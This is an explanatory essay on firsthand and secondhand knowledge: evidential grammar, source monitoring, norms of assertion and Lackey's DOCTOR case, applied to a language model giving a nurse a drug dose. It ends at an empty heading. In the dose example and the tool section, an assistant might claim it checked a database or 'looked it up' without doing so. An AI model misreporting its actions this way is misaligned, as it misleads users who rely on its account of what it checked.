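# Firsthand and secondhand knowledge in what AI systems assert

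## What is the difference between knowing something firsthand and knowing it secondhand?

Firsthand knowledge rests on a person's own observation or reasoning, while secondhand knowledge rests on someone else's word. A woman who watches rain fall on her garden knows firsthand that it is raining; her brother, who hears it from her, knows it secondhand. Philosophers study the difference because so much of what anyone knows is secondhand, and lawyers study it because courts question a witness who saw a crime differently from one who only heard about it. The difference now also matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce fluent statements on almost any subject from quite different sources: their training text, documents that a user supplies, their own working, and the output of other programs.

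### Knowing by being told

*Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker who identifies a plant as Pacific poison oak and warns a companion not to touch it. When the companion asks how the walker knows, the walker might cite Suneet, who lives in the area and knows a little about plants, or Margae, who has a doctorate in plant biology and studies this plant. The knowledge is secondhand either way, but the walker has better grounds if it came from Margae. Secondhand knowledge therefore varies in quality, and a hiker who inspects the leaves firsthand with an untrained eye may still do worse than someone who takes Margae's word.

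Reasoning can give firsthand knowledge, just as seeing and hearing can. The philosopher David Owens describes a case in which one person proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true. The prover knows it from the proof, while the friend may know it too without being able to reconstruct a single step.

People rely on others' word far more than they notice. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady pointed out that most people have never seen a birth, surveyed a coastline or made the observations that show the stars to be distant bodies. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, which reproduces his passage, also describes a limit on this reliance: a chain of testimony must end in somebody who knows the thing directly, for instance by perception. It also distinguishes how a belief began from what supports it now. Suppose a hearer believes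 that Joan is in Arkansas only because Mary says so. When a postcard from Joan arrives, the belief depends much less on Mary, although it began with her.

An **assertion** is an act of saying something in a way that presents it as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. Asking a question is not asserting, and neither is supposing something for the sake of argument. If an assertion turns out to be false, hearers disapprove and the speaker owes them an apology or an excuse. **Testimony** is a statement offered to others as a source of knowledge, in court or in ordinary life. Coady used a narrower definition, counting a statement as testimony only if the speaker has the competence or credentials to speak truly on the matter and the audience needs evidence on an open question. Elizabeth Fricker did not restrict the subject or the speaker's relation to it.

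**Warrant** is whatever entitles a speaker to believe or assert a claim, whether or not the speaker can state it. People who can name the capital of Mongolia may have warrant even if they have no idea where they learned it. Reductionists and non-reductionists disagree about how much warrant a hearer needs. If a friend who reports on sport for a living says that the home team won last night, it is clearly reasonable to believe her, but opinions divide if a stranger says it. Reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and these reasons can't just reduce to more testimony. Non-reductionists think the hearer has a right to believe the statement unless there are signs that it is false. Asking "How do you know?" is useful on both views, because the answer may provide the reasons reductionists require or reveal signs that the statement is false.

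### Languages that require an answer

An **evidential** is a word or grammatical form that marks how the speaker knows something, such as "I saw" or "reportedly". In English, using one is optional. According to Alexandra Aikhenvald's *Speaking about knowledge* (2023), linguists have described grammatical systems of evidentials in more than a quarter of the world's languages. In some of those languages, a sentence without one is incomplete. Tariana, an Arawak language of north-west Brazil, has five evidentials. The forms below come from everyday talk that Aikhenvald recorded in 2012 and reports in *Tenets of the 'unseen'*. Each is part of a sentence about the speaker's uncle frying chicken, and the last three place the frying in the recent past.

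| Verb form | Source it marks | The speaker's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| *di-merita-naka* | seen | watches him at it |
| *di-merita-mha* | sensed but not seen | smells the chicken |
| *di-merita-nhi-ka* | inferred from traces | notices grease on his hands and the smell on him |
| *di-merita-si-ka* | assumed | knows he can afford chicken, and he looks well fed |
| *di-merita-pida-ka* | reported | heard it from someone |

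Speakers who have several kinds of evidence prefer the marker for sight, then the one for the other senses, then inference, report and, last, assumption. A person who carelessly uses the wrong marker risks being thought incompetent or, worse, being accused of sorcery, because unexplained access to knowledge looks suspicious.

Aikhenvald argues that the reported form sounds doubtful, like "they say" in English, mostly because of translation. In Estonian it does suggest that the speaker will not vouch for the claim, but the corresponding particle in Nhêengatú, another Amazonian language, marks only hearsay. Source and confidence are separate, since a speaker can be certain of something heard from others. People can lie by choosing the wrong marker, but the marker gives the listener something to challenge. In an exchange in Wanka Quechua, a language of Peru, one speaker uses the reported form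 to say that the other has entered his house. The other first demands to know who says so. The first speaker then switches to the direct form and answers that many people saw it.

Speakers have had to decide which form to use for what they learn through new technology, and their choices differ. Tariana speakers treat what they watch on television as something seen. For what they have read, they use the assumed form, which is also used for general knowledge, whereas speakers of Shipibo-Konibo in Peru prefer the reported form for newspapers and books. For phone calls, the choice among the Tariana varied with how used to phones the speaker was. In 2012, a man without a phone of his own used the "sensed but not seen" form for what a caller had told him, while a younger politician who used his mobile every day chose the form for sight. When Aikhenvald looked surprised, the politician explained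 that it was as if he had seen the woman he spoke to.

### How people lose track of their sources

A speaker can honestly name the wrong source, because memory seldom records where information came from. Psychologists call working out a memory's origin **source monitoring**. According to Johnson and Mitchell's *Source Monitoring*, a memory typically carries no label saying "seen", "heard" or "imagined", so people infer its origin from its content. Memories of real events tend to include more detail about colour, sound, place and time than memories of imagined events, which hold more trace of the effort of imagining. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of a news story remembered as a voice without pictures, which probably came from the radio rather than television.

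People usually judge where a memory came from quickly and without noticing. Occasionally they check more slowly, as when someone clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. The quick judgments rely on average differences between kinds of memory, such as vividness, so they can be wrong, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking days. People sometimes tell a joke to the person they heard it from, or believe they have taken a pill when they only thought about taking it. They also mistake their own inferences for things they were told. In experiments from the 1970s, people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, and many later remembered hearing that he broke it.

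People also misremember who did what. In *Observation inflation as source confusion*, Neszmélyi and Pfister (2024) had participants move pictures of objects into a box on a screen, instruct an artificial agent to do it, or only read the instruction, then tested their memory for all of these sources the next day. Participants credited themselves with the agent's actions about as often as they credited the agent with their own. This makes it more likely that the errors occur because doing something and watching it done leave similar memories than because people have a special tendency to claim others' actions, as earlier researchers had suspected.

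A witness's account of an event can include details, true or false, that the witness was only told. In *The effects of alcohol and co-witness information on memory reports*, Bartlett, Albery and colleagues (2022) showed 67 pub customers a film of a theft and then a video of another witness, whose statement contained four true details and four false ones. When asked specific questions, a third of the customers repeated at least one false detail, but hearing the true details made people more accurate.

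Practice at marking sources may help people keep track of them. *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* reports that among Turkish-speaking three- and four-year-olds, skill with the verb forms for witnessed events predicted success at source monitoring, but skill with the forms for inferred events did not. This correlation in young children is only modest support for the idea. Researchers have since tested language models on Turkish evidentials and on source monitoring. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested how well models identify whether a word came from the user or from the model itself.

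### Four routes into a model's answer

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces a continuation of it, piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developers set by training. During training the model predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, web pages and other writing, and after each attempt a procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct piece slightly more probable. Further training turns the result into an assistant that answers questions. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed. The **context** changes from one conversation to the next. It is the text the model has before it while answering, including instructions, documents, results from other programs, and its own earlier output.

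A model's claim can come from its training text. If thousands of pages give Paris as the capital of France, training adjusts the model's weights so that it answers "Paris" when asked. **Parametric knowledge** is what a model can state in this way, with no document in its context. A **memorized claim** is one that it reproduces from training text without working it out. Training does not ordinarily record which page each fact came from. The adjustments from all the pages accumulate in the same weights, so a claim from a medical handbook and one from a careless forum post can come out in the same confident prose.

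A claim can also come from a document in the context, such as a file the user attached or a page a search system fetched. The model can then refer to the text while it writes its answer. It can copy a figure from the text, and although it may copy the wrong one, anyone who has the document can check the answer against it.

A model can also make a **derived claim**, which it reaches by reasoning or calculation while answering. Assistants often write intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and each step joins the context and influences what follows, much as writing down a column of figures helps a person add. An observer may find it hard to tell a derived claim from a memorized one. For example, a model that states "Twelve times twelve is 144" may have calculated the answer or recalled it from a multiplication table.

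The remaining way for a model to get information is through a tool, such as a calculator, search engine or database. The model writes a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software around the model recognises the request, runs the tool and inserts the output into the context, and the model continues from there. The software can log every request. But a model can also write "I looked it up" without having sent one.

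Firsthand and secondhand knowledge mix in an AI system's answers. The model's weights shape every answer, even one that copies a figure from a file, and a web search returns pages that other people wrote.

### Four sentences about a dose

Suppose a nurse attaches a patient's file and asks an assistant for the right dose of a drug, invented for this example. The assistant replies that the file lists the patient's weight as 70 kg, that the usual dose is 15 mg per kg, that this patient's dose is 1,050 mg, and that it checked a database of dangerous drug interactions. It states all four claims in the same tone, without hedging.

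| What the assistant says | How the claim arose | How the nurse could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The file gives a weight of 70 kg | read in the context | open the file |
| The usual dose is 15 mg per kg | recalled from training | consult a drug reference |
| The dose is therefore 1,050 mg | calculated | multiply 15 by 70 |
| It checked an interaction database | an act it reports | look in the log of tool requests |

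Each sentence can be wrong in a different way, and a test that suits one is useless for another. If the file is out of date and the patient now weighs 56 kg, the dose should be 840 mg. The assistant read the file correctly, so only weighing the patient will reveal the error. If the usual dose is actually 10 mg per kg, the patient should get 700 mg but is about to get 50% more. A nurse who checks the multiplication will find no mistake, because the error is in a number that went into it. The 1,050 mg is the only figure she can verify without trusting anyone, but it is no more reliable than the weight and rate used to calculate it.

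The arithmetic does not depend on the sentence about the database, but if that sentence is false, the nurse may skip a check she would otherwise have made. Even if it is true, it leaves out what the database returned. She will probably assume that nothing turned up, though the assistant has not said so.

The phrases "the file gives" and "I checked" are **source reports**, a model's own accounts of where its answer came from. **Provenance** is the actual origin of a claim, whatever the speaker says about it. A source report can be wrong about provenance even when the claim is true. Seventy kilograms is the conventional adult weight in pharmacology textbooks, so a model might well produce that number without having used the file. If the file also lists 70, the sentence is correct, but she can't tell from it that the model didn't use the file.

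Obligatory evidentials would not solve this problem by themselves. Under the conventions Aikhenvald recorded, a Tariana-speaking pharmacist would probably use the assumed form both for what she had read and for what she had reasoned out. She might therefore mark the weight, the usual dose and the total the same way, and use the visual form only for her own search of the database. A listener deciding what to re-check needs finer distinctions, and needs them to match what actually happened.

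It is harder to say whether any of the four is firsthand for the assistant. The pharmacist would have done the calculation and the search herself, but she would have relied on whoever wrote down the weight and the usual dose. To apply that division to a model, we have to decide whether its calculation is reasoning in the relevant sense, and whether a database result is more like an observation or more like a message from someone else. The nurse can ask the assistant how it knows, but where the pharmacist would answer from fallible memory, the assistant would generate more text, and the same question applies to where that text came from.

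## When is a speaker entitled to assert something they learned from others?

When the assistant tells the nurse that the usual dose is 15 mg per kg, it passes on something that other people worked out. Pharmacists do the same when they recite a dose from memory, and nobody objects, so secondhand knowledge must often be good enough to assert. Philosophers disagree about why it is good enough and when it isn't. Most of them look for a **norm of assertion**, a rule for what standing a speaker must have toward a claim to assert it properly. Such a rule may or may not bind a language model, but it would at least establish what a person in the assistant's place would owe the nurse.

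These norms concern only the speaker's grounds. *Knowledge and Assertion* (Anderson 2020) gives the example of a psychiatrist who learns over many sessions that a client is an alcoholic. If she tells an outsider, she breaks a confidence, but she can't be faulted for asserting something she didn't know.

### Four rules for speakers

| Norm | Rule | What "the usual dose is 15 mg per kg" would need |
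|---|---|---|
| Truth | Assert only what is true | The usual dose really is 15 mg per kg |
| Belief | Assert only what you believe | The speaker believes the figure |
| Reasonable to believe | Assert only what it is reasonable for you to believe, and partly for that reason | The speaker has good grounds, such as a current drug reference, even if the reference has a misprint |
| Knowledge | Assert only what you know | The figure is right, and the speaker believes it on grounds good enough for knowledge |

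The belief norm rules out lying and little else, so most philosophers who start from belief add that the speaker must have good reasons for the belief. The truth norm has a different problem, which is that it permits lucky guesses. *Norms of Assertion* (Carter and Gordon, 2011) describes a crime victim who can't remember his attacker's face but wants someone punished, and so picks out number three in a police line-up. Even if number three is guilty, the victim was not entitled to accuse him. Defenders of the truth norm can answer that anyone who seriously tries to follow it will need evidence, because they can't otherwise tell which claims are true.

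### The case for the knowledge norm

In *Knowing and asserting* (1996), Timothy Williamson supposed that a rule might define assertion, as the rules of chess define chess, and looked at what this would explain. He proposed the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. Someone who breaks this rule still makes an assertion, just as someone can give an order without the authority to give it.

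The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* collects the evidence, much of it from ordinary conversation. Suppose a colleague says that the pharmacy is shut. You can fairly ask her "How do you know?", although she said nothing about knowing. Peter Unger noticed that she can't avoid the question by replying that she never claimed to know. She can say "Well, I think it's shut" instead, but that is a weaker claim. "Do you know that?" is a sharper challenge, and "You don't know that!" rejects her authority altogether. If someone asks her whether the pharmacy is shut, she can also decline to answer by saying "I don't know", even though the question was about the pharmacy and not about her.

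John Turri's observations about questions count against the view of some philosophers that a speaker must be certain of a claim, rather than just know it, to assert it. People use "Is the pharmacy shut?" and "Do you know whether the pharmacy is shut?" to ask for the same thing, but "Are you certain that it's shut?" would be a strange way to open the subject.

Lotteries provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose a lottery with 10,000 tickets and one prize has been drawn, but the result hasn't been announced. Any given ticket has a 99.99% chance of having lost, which is better odds than people have for many things they assert without hesitation. Yet many people feel it would be wrong to tell the holder flatly, "Your ticket lost." The knowledge norm explains this if, as many also feel, the speaker doesn't know that the ticket lost. A norm that required only high probability would allow the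 assertion. But Turri, who defends a version of the knowledge norm, leaves lotteries out of his argument in *The Express Knowledge Account* because he sees nothing wrong with saying that you will lose.

The remaining argument starts from a puzzle that G. E. Moore raised, now known as **Moore's paradox**. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd. It doesn't contradict itself, though, since dogs could bark without the speaker knowing it. The knowledge norm accounts for the absurdity in a few steps:

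1. To assert the whole sentence properly, the speaker must know the whole sentence.
2. Someone who knows that two things are both so knows each of them. The speaker must therefore know that dogs bark, and must also know that he doesn't know it.
3. Nobody can know something false. If he knows that he doesn't know that dogs bark, then he doesn't know it.
4. So he would have to know that dogs bark and also not know it, which is impossible.

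The sentence can be true, but nobody can be in a position to assert it. This can't be derived from the truth norm, because asserting the sentence breaks that rule only if the sentence is false. Matthew Weiner, who defends the truth norm, therefore has to explain the oddity by general principles of cooperative conversation. Moore's explanation was that a person who asserts something implies that he knows it. According to *Assertion and Its Many Norms* (2017), Williamson thinks his rule already covers this, because people who do anything that requires authority present themselves as having that authority.

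The argument from "How do you know?" seems the most useful of these for secondhand claims. It doesn't depend on intuitions about lotteries, and "I read it in the drug reference" is a good answer to the question. The knowledge norm doesn't require speakers to have found out for themselves what they assert.

### Asserting without knowing

The usual complaint is that the norm is too strict. In an example from Carter and Gordon, Lewis sees James's car outside the opera house, knows that James loves opera, and says that James is at the opera. But James had parked there and gone for a walk. It seems harsh to say that Lewis did anything improper. Williamson answers that Lewis broke the norm but has a good excuse, since he reasonably thought he knew. Critics find this too convenient, because it lets defenders of the norm call an assertion both reasonable and improper.

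Jennifer Lackey objects to the knowledge norm because she thinks a speaker may sometimes assert what he doesn't believe. Her example is Sebastian, a paediatrician who has done extensive research on childhood vaccines and knows that the evidence shows no link with autism. His daughter is then diagnosed with autism soon after a vaccination, and in his grief he stops believing the evidence. When a patient's parents ask about the rumours of a link, he recognises that his doubts probably come from the trauma and tells them that there is no connection. Lackey considers this assertion proper, although Sebastian neither believes nor knows what he says.

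Her alternative, the reasonable-to-believe norm in the table, requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, and that the speaker assert it at least partly because it is reasonable to believe. Sebastian meets both conditions. The second condition excludes someone who has good evidence that a co-worker forgot to set the alarm but accuses him only to avoid suspicion herself.

Lackey's norm, however, doesn't forbid Moore's sentences. It would let Sebastian tell the parents "There is no connection, but I don't believe that", so Lackey has to explain in some other way what is wrong with saying this. Williamson, quoted on this point in Carter's *Assertion, Uniqueness and Epistemic Hypocrisy*, would say that other norms can override the knowledge norm. On that account, Sebastian's duty to his patients outweighs the knowledge norm, but this doesn't show that there is no such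 norm.

Sanford Goldberg thinks the standard is more flexible. The epistemic standing a speaker needs, in his view, depends on what speaker and hearer can both reasonably take for granted, including how much the hearer needs and how good the available information is. In a philosophy seminar, where nobody expects to settle the question, a reasonable belief may be enough. An assertion about the drug dose a nurse is about to give would presumably have to meet a much higher standard.

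### When may the hearer believe it?

The nurse has to decide whether to believe the figure. Reductionists require positive reasons for trust, but they disagree about what those reasons must support.

Global reductionists want a hearer to have reasons to think that people's statements are generally reliable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such reasons are hard to collect without already trusting someone. To check what Alice said, a hearer might ask Bill, and then need Carly to confirm that Bill is reliable. Eventually the hearer must either return to Alice or find yet another person. People are also much more reliable on some subjects than on others. Most can say accurately what music they like, but fewer can be trusted about politics.

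Local reductionists avoid this by requiring reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. A man whose friend often announces a new pet can visit to check, and after a few visits he has evidence of the friend's reliability that doesn't depend on anyone's word. But three-year-olds have no such evidence about their parents, and a traveller in an unfamiliar country has none about the stranger who gives directions to the hotel. It seems wrong to conclude that neither can learn anything from what they are told.

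Non-reductionists treat trust as a default. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares this to the way a computer saves a document to the current drive unless the user chooses another. A driver who asks the way to a petrol station follows the answer unless she has heard that the station closed. The default doesn't extend to everything people say. Drivers are rightly more careful with long and complicated directions, and nobody has to accept a stranger's opinions about property tax.

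Critics reply that such a default makes people gullible. Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English. The person reads in it that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The person has no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but no reason to trust it either, and believing it seems irrational. Defaults that work among people may depend on extensive background experience with people.

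Lackey's own view is a compromise. The hearer needs enough reason to make trust not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. The nurse might meet the first condition by comparing twenty of the assistant's earlier doses with a drug reference and finding them all correct. The second condition depends on the assistant, which could still be unreliable about this drug despite her checks.

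### Can testimony create knowledge?

On one natural account, called the **transmission view**, speakers pass on knowledge they already have, so a hearer can learn something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Its supporters compare testimony to memory, since a person can't remember something he never knew. If they are right, the knowledge norm has an obvious purpose, because a speaker who breaks it has no knowledge to pass on.

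Lackey's best-known counterexample involves a teacher called Stella, whose creationist convictions prevent her from believing that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She has read the textbooks and teaches this to her fourth-grade class anyway. The pupils believe her, and they now seem to know something she doesn't. In another case, an optometrist wrongly tells Persia that eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and tells her friend Fred about it. Given what she had heard, Persia had no right to trust her eyes, but they were working well and Fred has no reason to doubt her. Lackey concludes that Fred can know about the badger even if Persia doesn't.

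A hearer can also fail to gain knowledge from a speaker who has it. Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but he would have believed him just as firmly even if he had strong evidence that Kevin was joking. Lackey argues that Quinn doesn't know that Kevin is moving.

Defenders of the transmission view have refined it in response, and some versions may escape these cases. Stella's case is the most troublesome because what reaches her pupils is so plainly reliable. The biologists knew, the textbooks recorded what they knew, and Stella repeated it accurately. Someone who accepts the knowledge norm can still say that she broke it. If she did, her pupils gained knowledge from an improper assertion, so whether a speaker may assert something is a separate question from whether a hearer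 can learn it.

Philosophers also disagree about what the hearer's belief rests on. According to the **inheritance view**, it rests on the speaker's own evidence. Suppose someone steals the curry from a restaurant. One detective has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, another has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone, and each tells the owner only that there was exactly one thief. The owner seems well justified in believing them, but if she inherits both bodies of evidence, her evidence conflicts. Two sources can therefore agree on a claim without the hearer knowing that their reasons for it conflict.

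Others prefer the **assurance view**, on which a speaker who tells someone something offers a kind of guarantee that supports the hearer's belief. This fits the idea that asserting something makes a speaker answerable for it. Critics of the view point to eavesdroppers. If Evelyn overhears a friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open, she has received no guarantee, yet her belief seems no worse founded than yours. You can complain to the friend if the shop turns out to be shut, and Evelyn can't, but that gives you no extra evidence that it's open.

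### The doctor who only knows the diagnosis

The four norms in the table are minimum requirements for asserting something. Many philosophers have also assumed that knowing something is enough to entitle a speaker to assert it. Lackey argued against this assumption in *Assertion and isolated second-hand knowledge* (2011), using a case called DOCTOR that philosophers have discussed ever since.

Matilda, an oncologist with fifteen years' experience, has ordered an ultrasound and an MRI for Derek, who has severe abdominal pain. The results come in on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student training in oncology, reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that Derek has pancreatic cancer. She doesn't describe the results or give her reasons. Matilda then tells Derek, correctly, that he has pancreatic cancer.

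Lackey thinks Matilda knows the diagnosis, because it is correct, Nancy is reliable, and Matilda has good reason to trust her. But this is **isolated secondhand knowledge**, meaning that it comes entirely from someone else's word and Matilda knows almost nothing else that bears on the matter. Lackey sees a problem with this only when the hearer has a right to expect more, as Derek does from his oncologist. Matilda should be able to explain or defend the diagnosis at least in part. If Derek asked what the scans showed or how large the tumour was, she would have nothing to tell him, and Lackey says he could fairly feel "epistemically cheated". Lackey concludes that Matilda may not flatly assert the diagnosis, even though she knows it.

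Peter Milne accepts that Matilda did something wrong, but he thinks she failed in her job as a doctor and was still entitled to assert the diagnosis. Lackey disagrees. She argues that the medical profession expects specialists to have more than a colleague's word because a diagnosis based only on that is worth less to the patient. If the profession dropped the expectation, patients would lose their reason for consulting specialists.

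In *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, Benton changes the case so that Nancy is a fellow oncologist and sits in on the appointment while Matilda breaks the news. Matilda's grounds are the same as before, but her statement no longer seems improper, because Nancy can answer Derek's questions. If so, Matilda's grounds can't have been the problem. Someone might object that Matilda is now speaking for both of them. Benton replies that she could do that with Nancy absent too, by saying "we're sorry to have to tell you".

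Benton also thinks readers' reactions depend on what they imagine Derek wants. If Derek only wants a competent oncologist to look at his scans, he got that, at least in Lackey's later version of the case, where Nancy is a colleague. If he wants Matilda's own opinion, her statement misleads him about whose opinion he is hearing. She could correct this by saying that she hasn't yet been through the results, that the diagnosis is not in doubt, and that they should meet again soon to discuss it. Lackey thinks Derek could still resent a flat assertion with a disclaimer attached. Benton finds this implausible and suspects that any remaining resentment is moral or professional. He also finds it awkward that Lackey approves of Sebastian, who has evidence for what he says but doesn't believe it, while disapproving of Matilda, who knows that what she says is true.

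Carter and Gordon side with Lackey and try to specify what Matilda is missing. They argue that she needs to understand why Derek's condition received that diagnosis, including what in the results pointed to pancreatic cancer and ruled out the alternatives. They compare her to a maths teacher who can say only that the answer key marks a pupil's answer wrong. General mastery of oncology wouldn't be enough on their view, since a world authority who hadn't seen Derek's results would be in the same position. It isn't necessary either, because Derek would have no complaint about a technician who could only read scans for pancreatic cancer. Nor does Matilda need to know why Derek developed cancer, which a friend of his sister's might know. They require an understanding of the reasons behind a claim for only some assertions, since anyone who can see a bird may say that it is yellow.

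J. Adam Carter later lost confidence in the argument. Benton had asked whether people expect experts to have examined the evidence themselves, and whether they always expect an explanation. Carter admits that he isn't sure how to answer. He now prefers a case in which an adoption agency tells Nina that a husky is safe around children. Nina tells her friend Irene that the dog is safe, and Irene adopts it. Nina wants a husky too, but she wouldn't have adopted this one without better evidence. Carter calls this epistemic hypocrisy. Irene expected that if the evidence was good enough for Nina to tell her the dog was safe, it would be good enough for Nina to act on. The case improves on DOCTOR because it doesn't depend on what anyone expects of experts.

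A different response is to deny that Matilda knows. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, attribute this reply to Mona Simion. On their reading, Simion thinks Matilda has too little evidence, whereas Lackey thinks she has enough evidence but of the wrong kind. Anderson defends a similar view. Anderson argues that cancers differ in stage, size and danger, and that an oncologist who knows a patient has one should be able to draw conclusions about surgery or the risk of its spreading, which Matilda can't do. Anderson thinks she wouldn't know even if she were only mentioning the case to her husband over dinner, an assertion that Lackey finds unobjectionable.

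This seems too demanding. A commuter can know that a bridge is closed without knowing why, for how long or whether the damage is serious. Carter warns that denying Matilda knowledge leads towards scepticism, which is a fair worry because so much of what people know consists of single facts they heard from someone reliable.

### Could science manage without it?

Bird and Hills don't share the feeling that Matilda did wrong, and they offer cases that suggest the opposite. A family doctor orders blood tests because she suspects that a patient still has an infection. The laboratory instead reports anaemia, which she had no reason to expect, and she tells him that he is anaemic. Her knowledge is isolated and secondhand, yet nobody would object. That may be because she couldn't have analysed the blood herself, so they add a haematologist who could. Her laboratory sends her the raw data only when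 they are hard to interpret, and otherwise it sends just the result. It would be very odd if she could announce her diagnosis in the difficult cases but not in the clear ones.

Bird and Hills also find that Lackey's view has a peculiar consequence. Suppose the hospital's statistics show that Nancy's diagnoses are extremely reliable. On this view, Matilda may then say "Nancy knows that you have cancer", because that rests on the statistics and Nancy's report, neither of which requires expertise in oncology. She may also say "If Nancy knows it, then it's true", as anyone may. But she may not draw the conclusion and tell Derek that he has cancer.

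Their main argument is that science depends on assertions like Matilda's. They imagine Fabiola, a physicist who wants to know whether some hypothesis *q* is true. One team establishes by experiment that *p*, and another proves mathematically that if *p* then *q*. Each team leader tells her the result and assures her that it is certain, and she announces all three claims to the press. If Lackey is right, Fabiola should not assert *p* or "if *p* then *q*", although they are her only reasons for *q*. She could have spent weeks checking both, but she would probably have been less reliable than the teams. Bird and Hills also mention Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer during the COVID-19 pandemic, who gave televised briefings full of figures that other people had analysed. Whitty is a less convincing example, and easier for Lackey to explain away than the haematologist, because an epidemiologist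 who works with such figures every day knows a good deal that bears on them, so his knowledge may not have been isolated.

Bird and Hills still have to explain why other philosophers feel that Matilda did wrong, and they think the answer is what hearers have been led to expect. In another of Lackey's cases, a NASA manager who has neglected his duties tells a congressional hearing, purely on a colleague's word, that a failed O-ring seal destroyed the Challenger space shuttle. The committee can feel cheated, because it invited him to give his expert judgment on exactly that question. Bird and Hills then imagine a nuclear engineer who mentions the same O-ring in passing, also on her colleagues' word, to illustrate a point about reactor design, and they say nobody would feel cheated by her. They speculate that they feel no indignation on Derek's behalf because they use a national health service,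 where patients care less about which doctor did the work than patients who pay a specialist's fee do.

They add a subtler explanation. The committee chose the manager for his technical credentials, which show that he is reliable when he applies his technical skill, but not that he is a good judge of whom to believe. If he relies on a colleague, the committee may come to know what destroyed the shuttle without being able to tell that it knows.

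They argue that knowledge is enough to entitle scientific and medical experts to assert something, but they leave open whether it is enough in other subjects. Alexander Bird thinks it is always enough, and Alison Hills disagrees. Within medicine, their argument seems to me stronger than Lackey's because it relies on everyday practices that work well, while hers relies on a reaction to one case that many readers don't share.

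### Why "it is delicious" suggests a taste

Some claims seem to require firsthand experience from everyone. If a friend says "The curry is delicious", listeners assume that she has tasted it, and she can't comfortably add "but I haven't tried it". Linguists call this the **acquaintance inference**. Listeners also make it when she says "The curry isn't tasty". They don't make it when she signals that her evidence is indirect, so a person who has only read the reviews can say "The curry must be delicious" or "Apparently it's delicious". A waiter can say "The curry contains peanuts" on the cook's word without suggesting that he has tried it.

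The knowledge norm would explain this if nobody could know that a dish is delicious without tasting it. But someone whose ten most discerning friends all praise the curry has excellent reason to order it, and she may know it's good. If she does, then a speaker can know something and still be wrong to flatly assert it, even when no expert is involved. Lackey gives examples of this kind, in which ordinary people pass on judgments about food and films. Benton responds that he doesn't share the intuition that these speakers know.

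According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend's word can justify believing that a taco truck is open, but it is much less clear whether it can justify believing that the mural on the truck is beautiful. Philosophers also disagree about moral claims. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, pessimists see something wrong with taking moral views on another person's say-so, while optimists think this is no worse than learning ordinary facts that way. Bird and Hills allow that in ethics and aesthetics people may need to reach their own judgment and understand the reasons for it, in which case dividing the intellectual work among them would defeat the purpose.

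Another of Lackey's cases is borderline. Josie writes in a letter of recommendation that a student has "very polished writing skills". She has taught him for only a few weeks and hasn't read any of his writing, but a trustworthy colleague told her so. Josie is easier to fault than Matilda because "polished" is partly a judgment of taste, and the letter's readers want Josie's own opinion of his prose.

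### What the speaker of "15 mg per kg" would owe

Stating a usual dose doesn't imply that the speaker ran the trials. If the assistant told the nurse that the children's syrup tastes pleasant, she could reasonably ask who had tasted it, but she has no such complaint about a figure. A person in the assistant's place could therefore recall the dose from someone else's work and properly assert it under any of the four norms. The norms give different results when the figure is wrong or its source is unreliable. If the usual dose is really 10 mg per kg, the assertion breaks the truth and knowledge norms, but a speaker who relied on a misprinted handbook might still satisfy Lackey's. If the figure is right but comes from a careless forum post, the speaker meets the truth norm by luck and fails the knowledge norm.

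The views about DOCTOR add further demands:

- Lackey would ask whether the nurse is consulting an expert. A porter who reads a number off a wall chart needs no more than the chart. A speaker who acts as a clinical adviser should be able to say something in support of the figure.
- Carter and Gordon's requirement would be that the adviser understands why reference works settled on 15, for instance because lower doses failed and higher ones caused harm. Knowing the drug's whole chemistry would be unnecessary.
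- Benton would probably be satisfied if a pharmacist on the ward could explain the figure, or if the speaker said openly that it came from memory and that the explanation would have to wait.
- Anderson might deny that the speaker knows the dose at all, if she couldn't say how it changes for a patient with failing kidneys.
- For Bird and Hills, knowing the figure is enough, whoever worked it out. But if the hospital has told its nurses that the adviser looks up every dose, a recalled figure disappoints a fair expectation even when it is correct.

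Matilda can also name Nancy when Derek asks how she knows, which is an advantage because he can then ask Nancy himself. A speaker who remembers the dose but not its source may have just as much warrant, but can't refer the nurse to anyone. The nurse's past experience with the adviser may not help her either, since she learns very little about whether the adviser picks reliable sources for a dose from seeing the adviser get a hundred multiplications right.

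## Can a language model assert or testify at all?

A pharmacist who tells a nurse that the usual dose is 15 mg per kg has to meet some norm of assertion. If a language model produces the same sentence, it isn't obvious that anyone has asserted anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, imagine ants that happen to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants assert nothing, and nobody would fault them if the sentence were false. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot is more like the ants or the pharmacist, and some put it in between. The answer affects what the nurse may believe and whom she can hold responsible if the dose is wrong.

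### The case that chatbots assert

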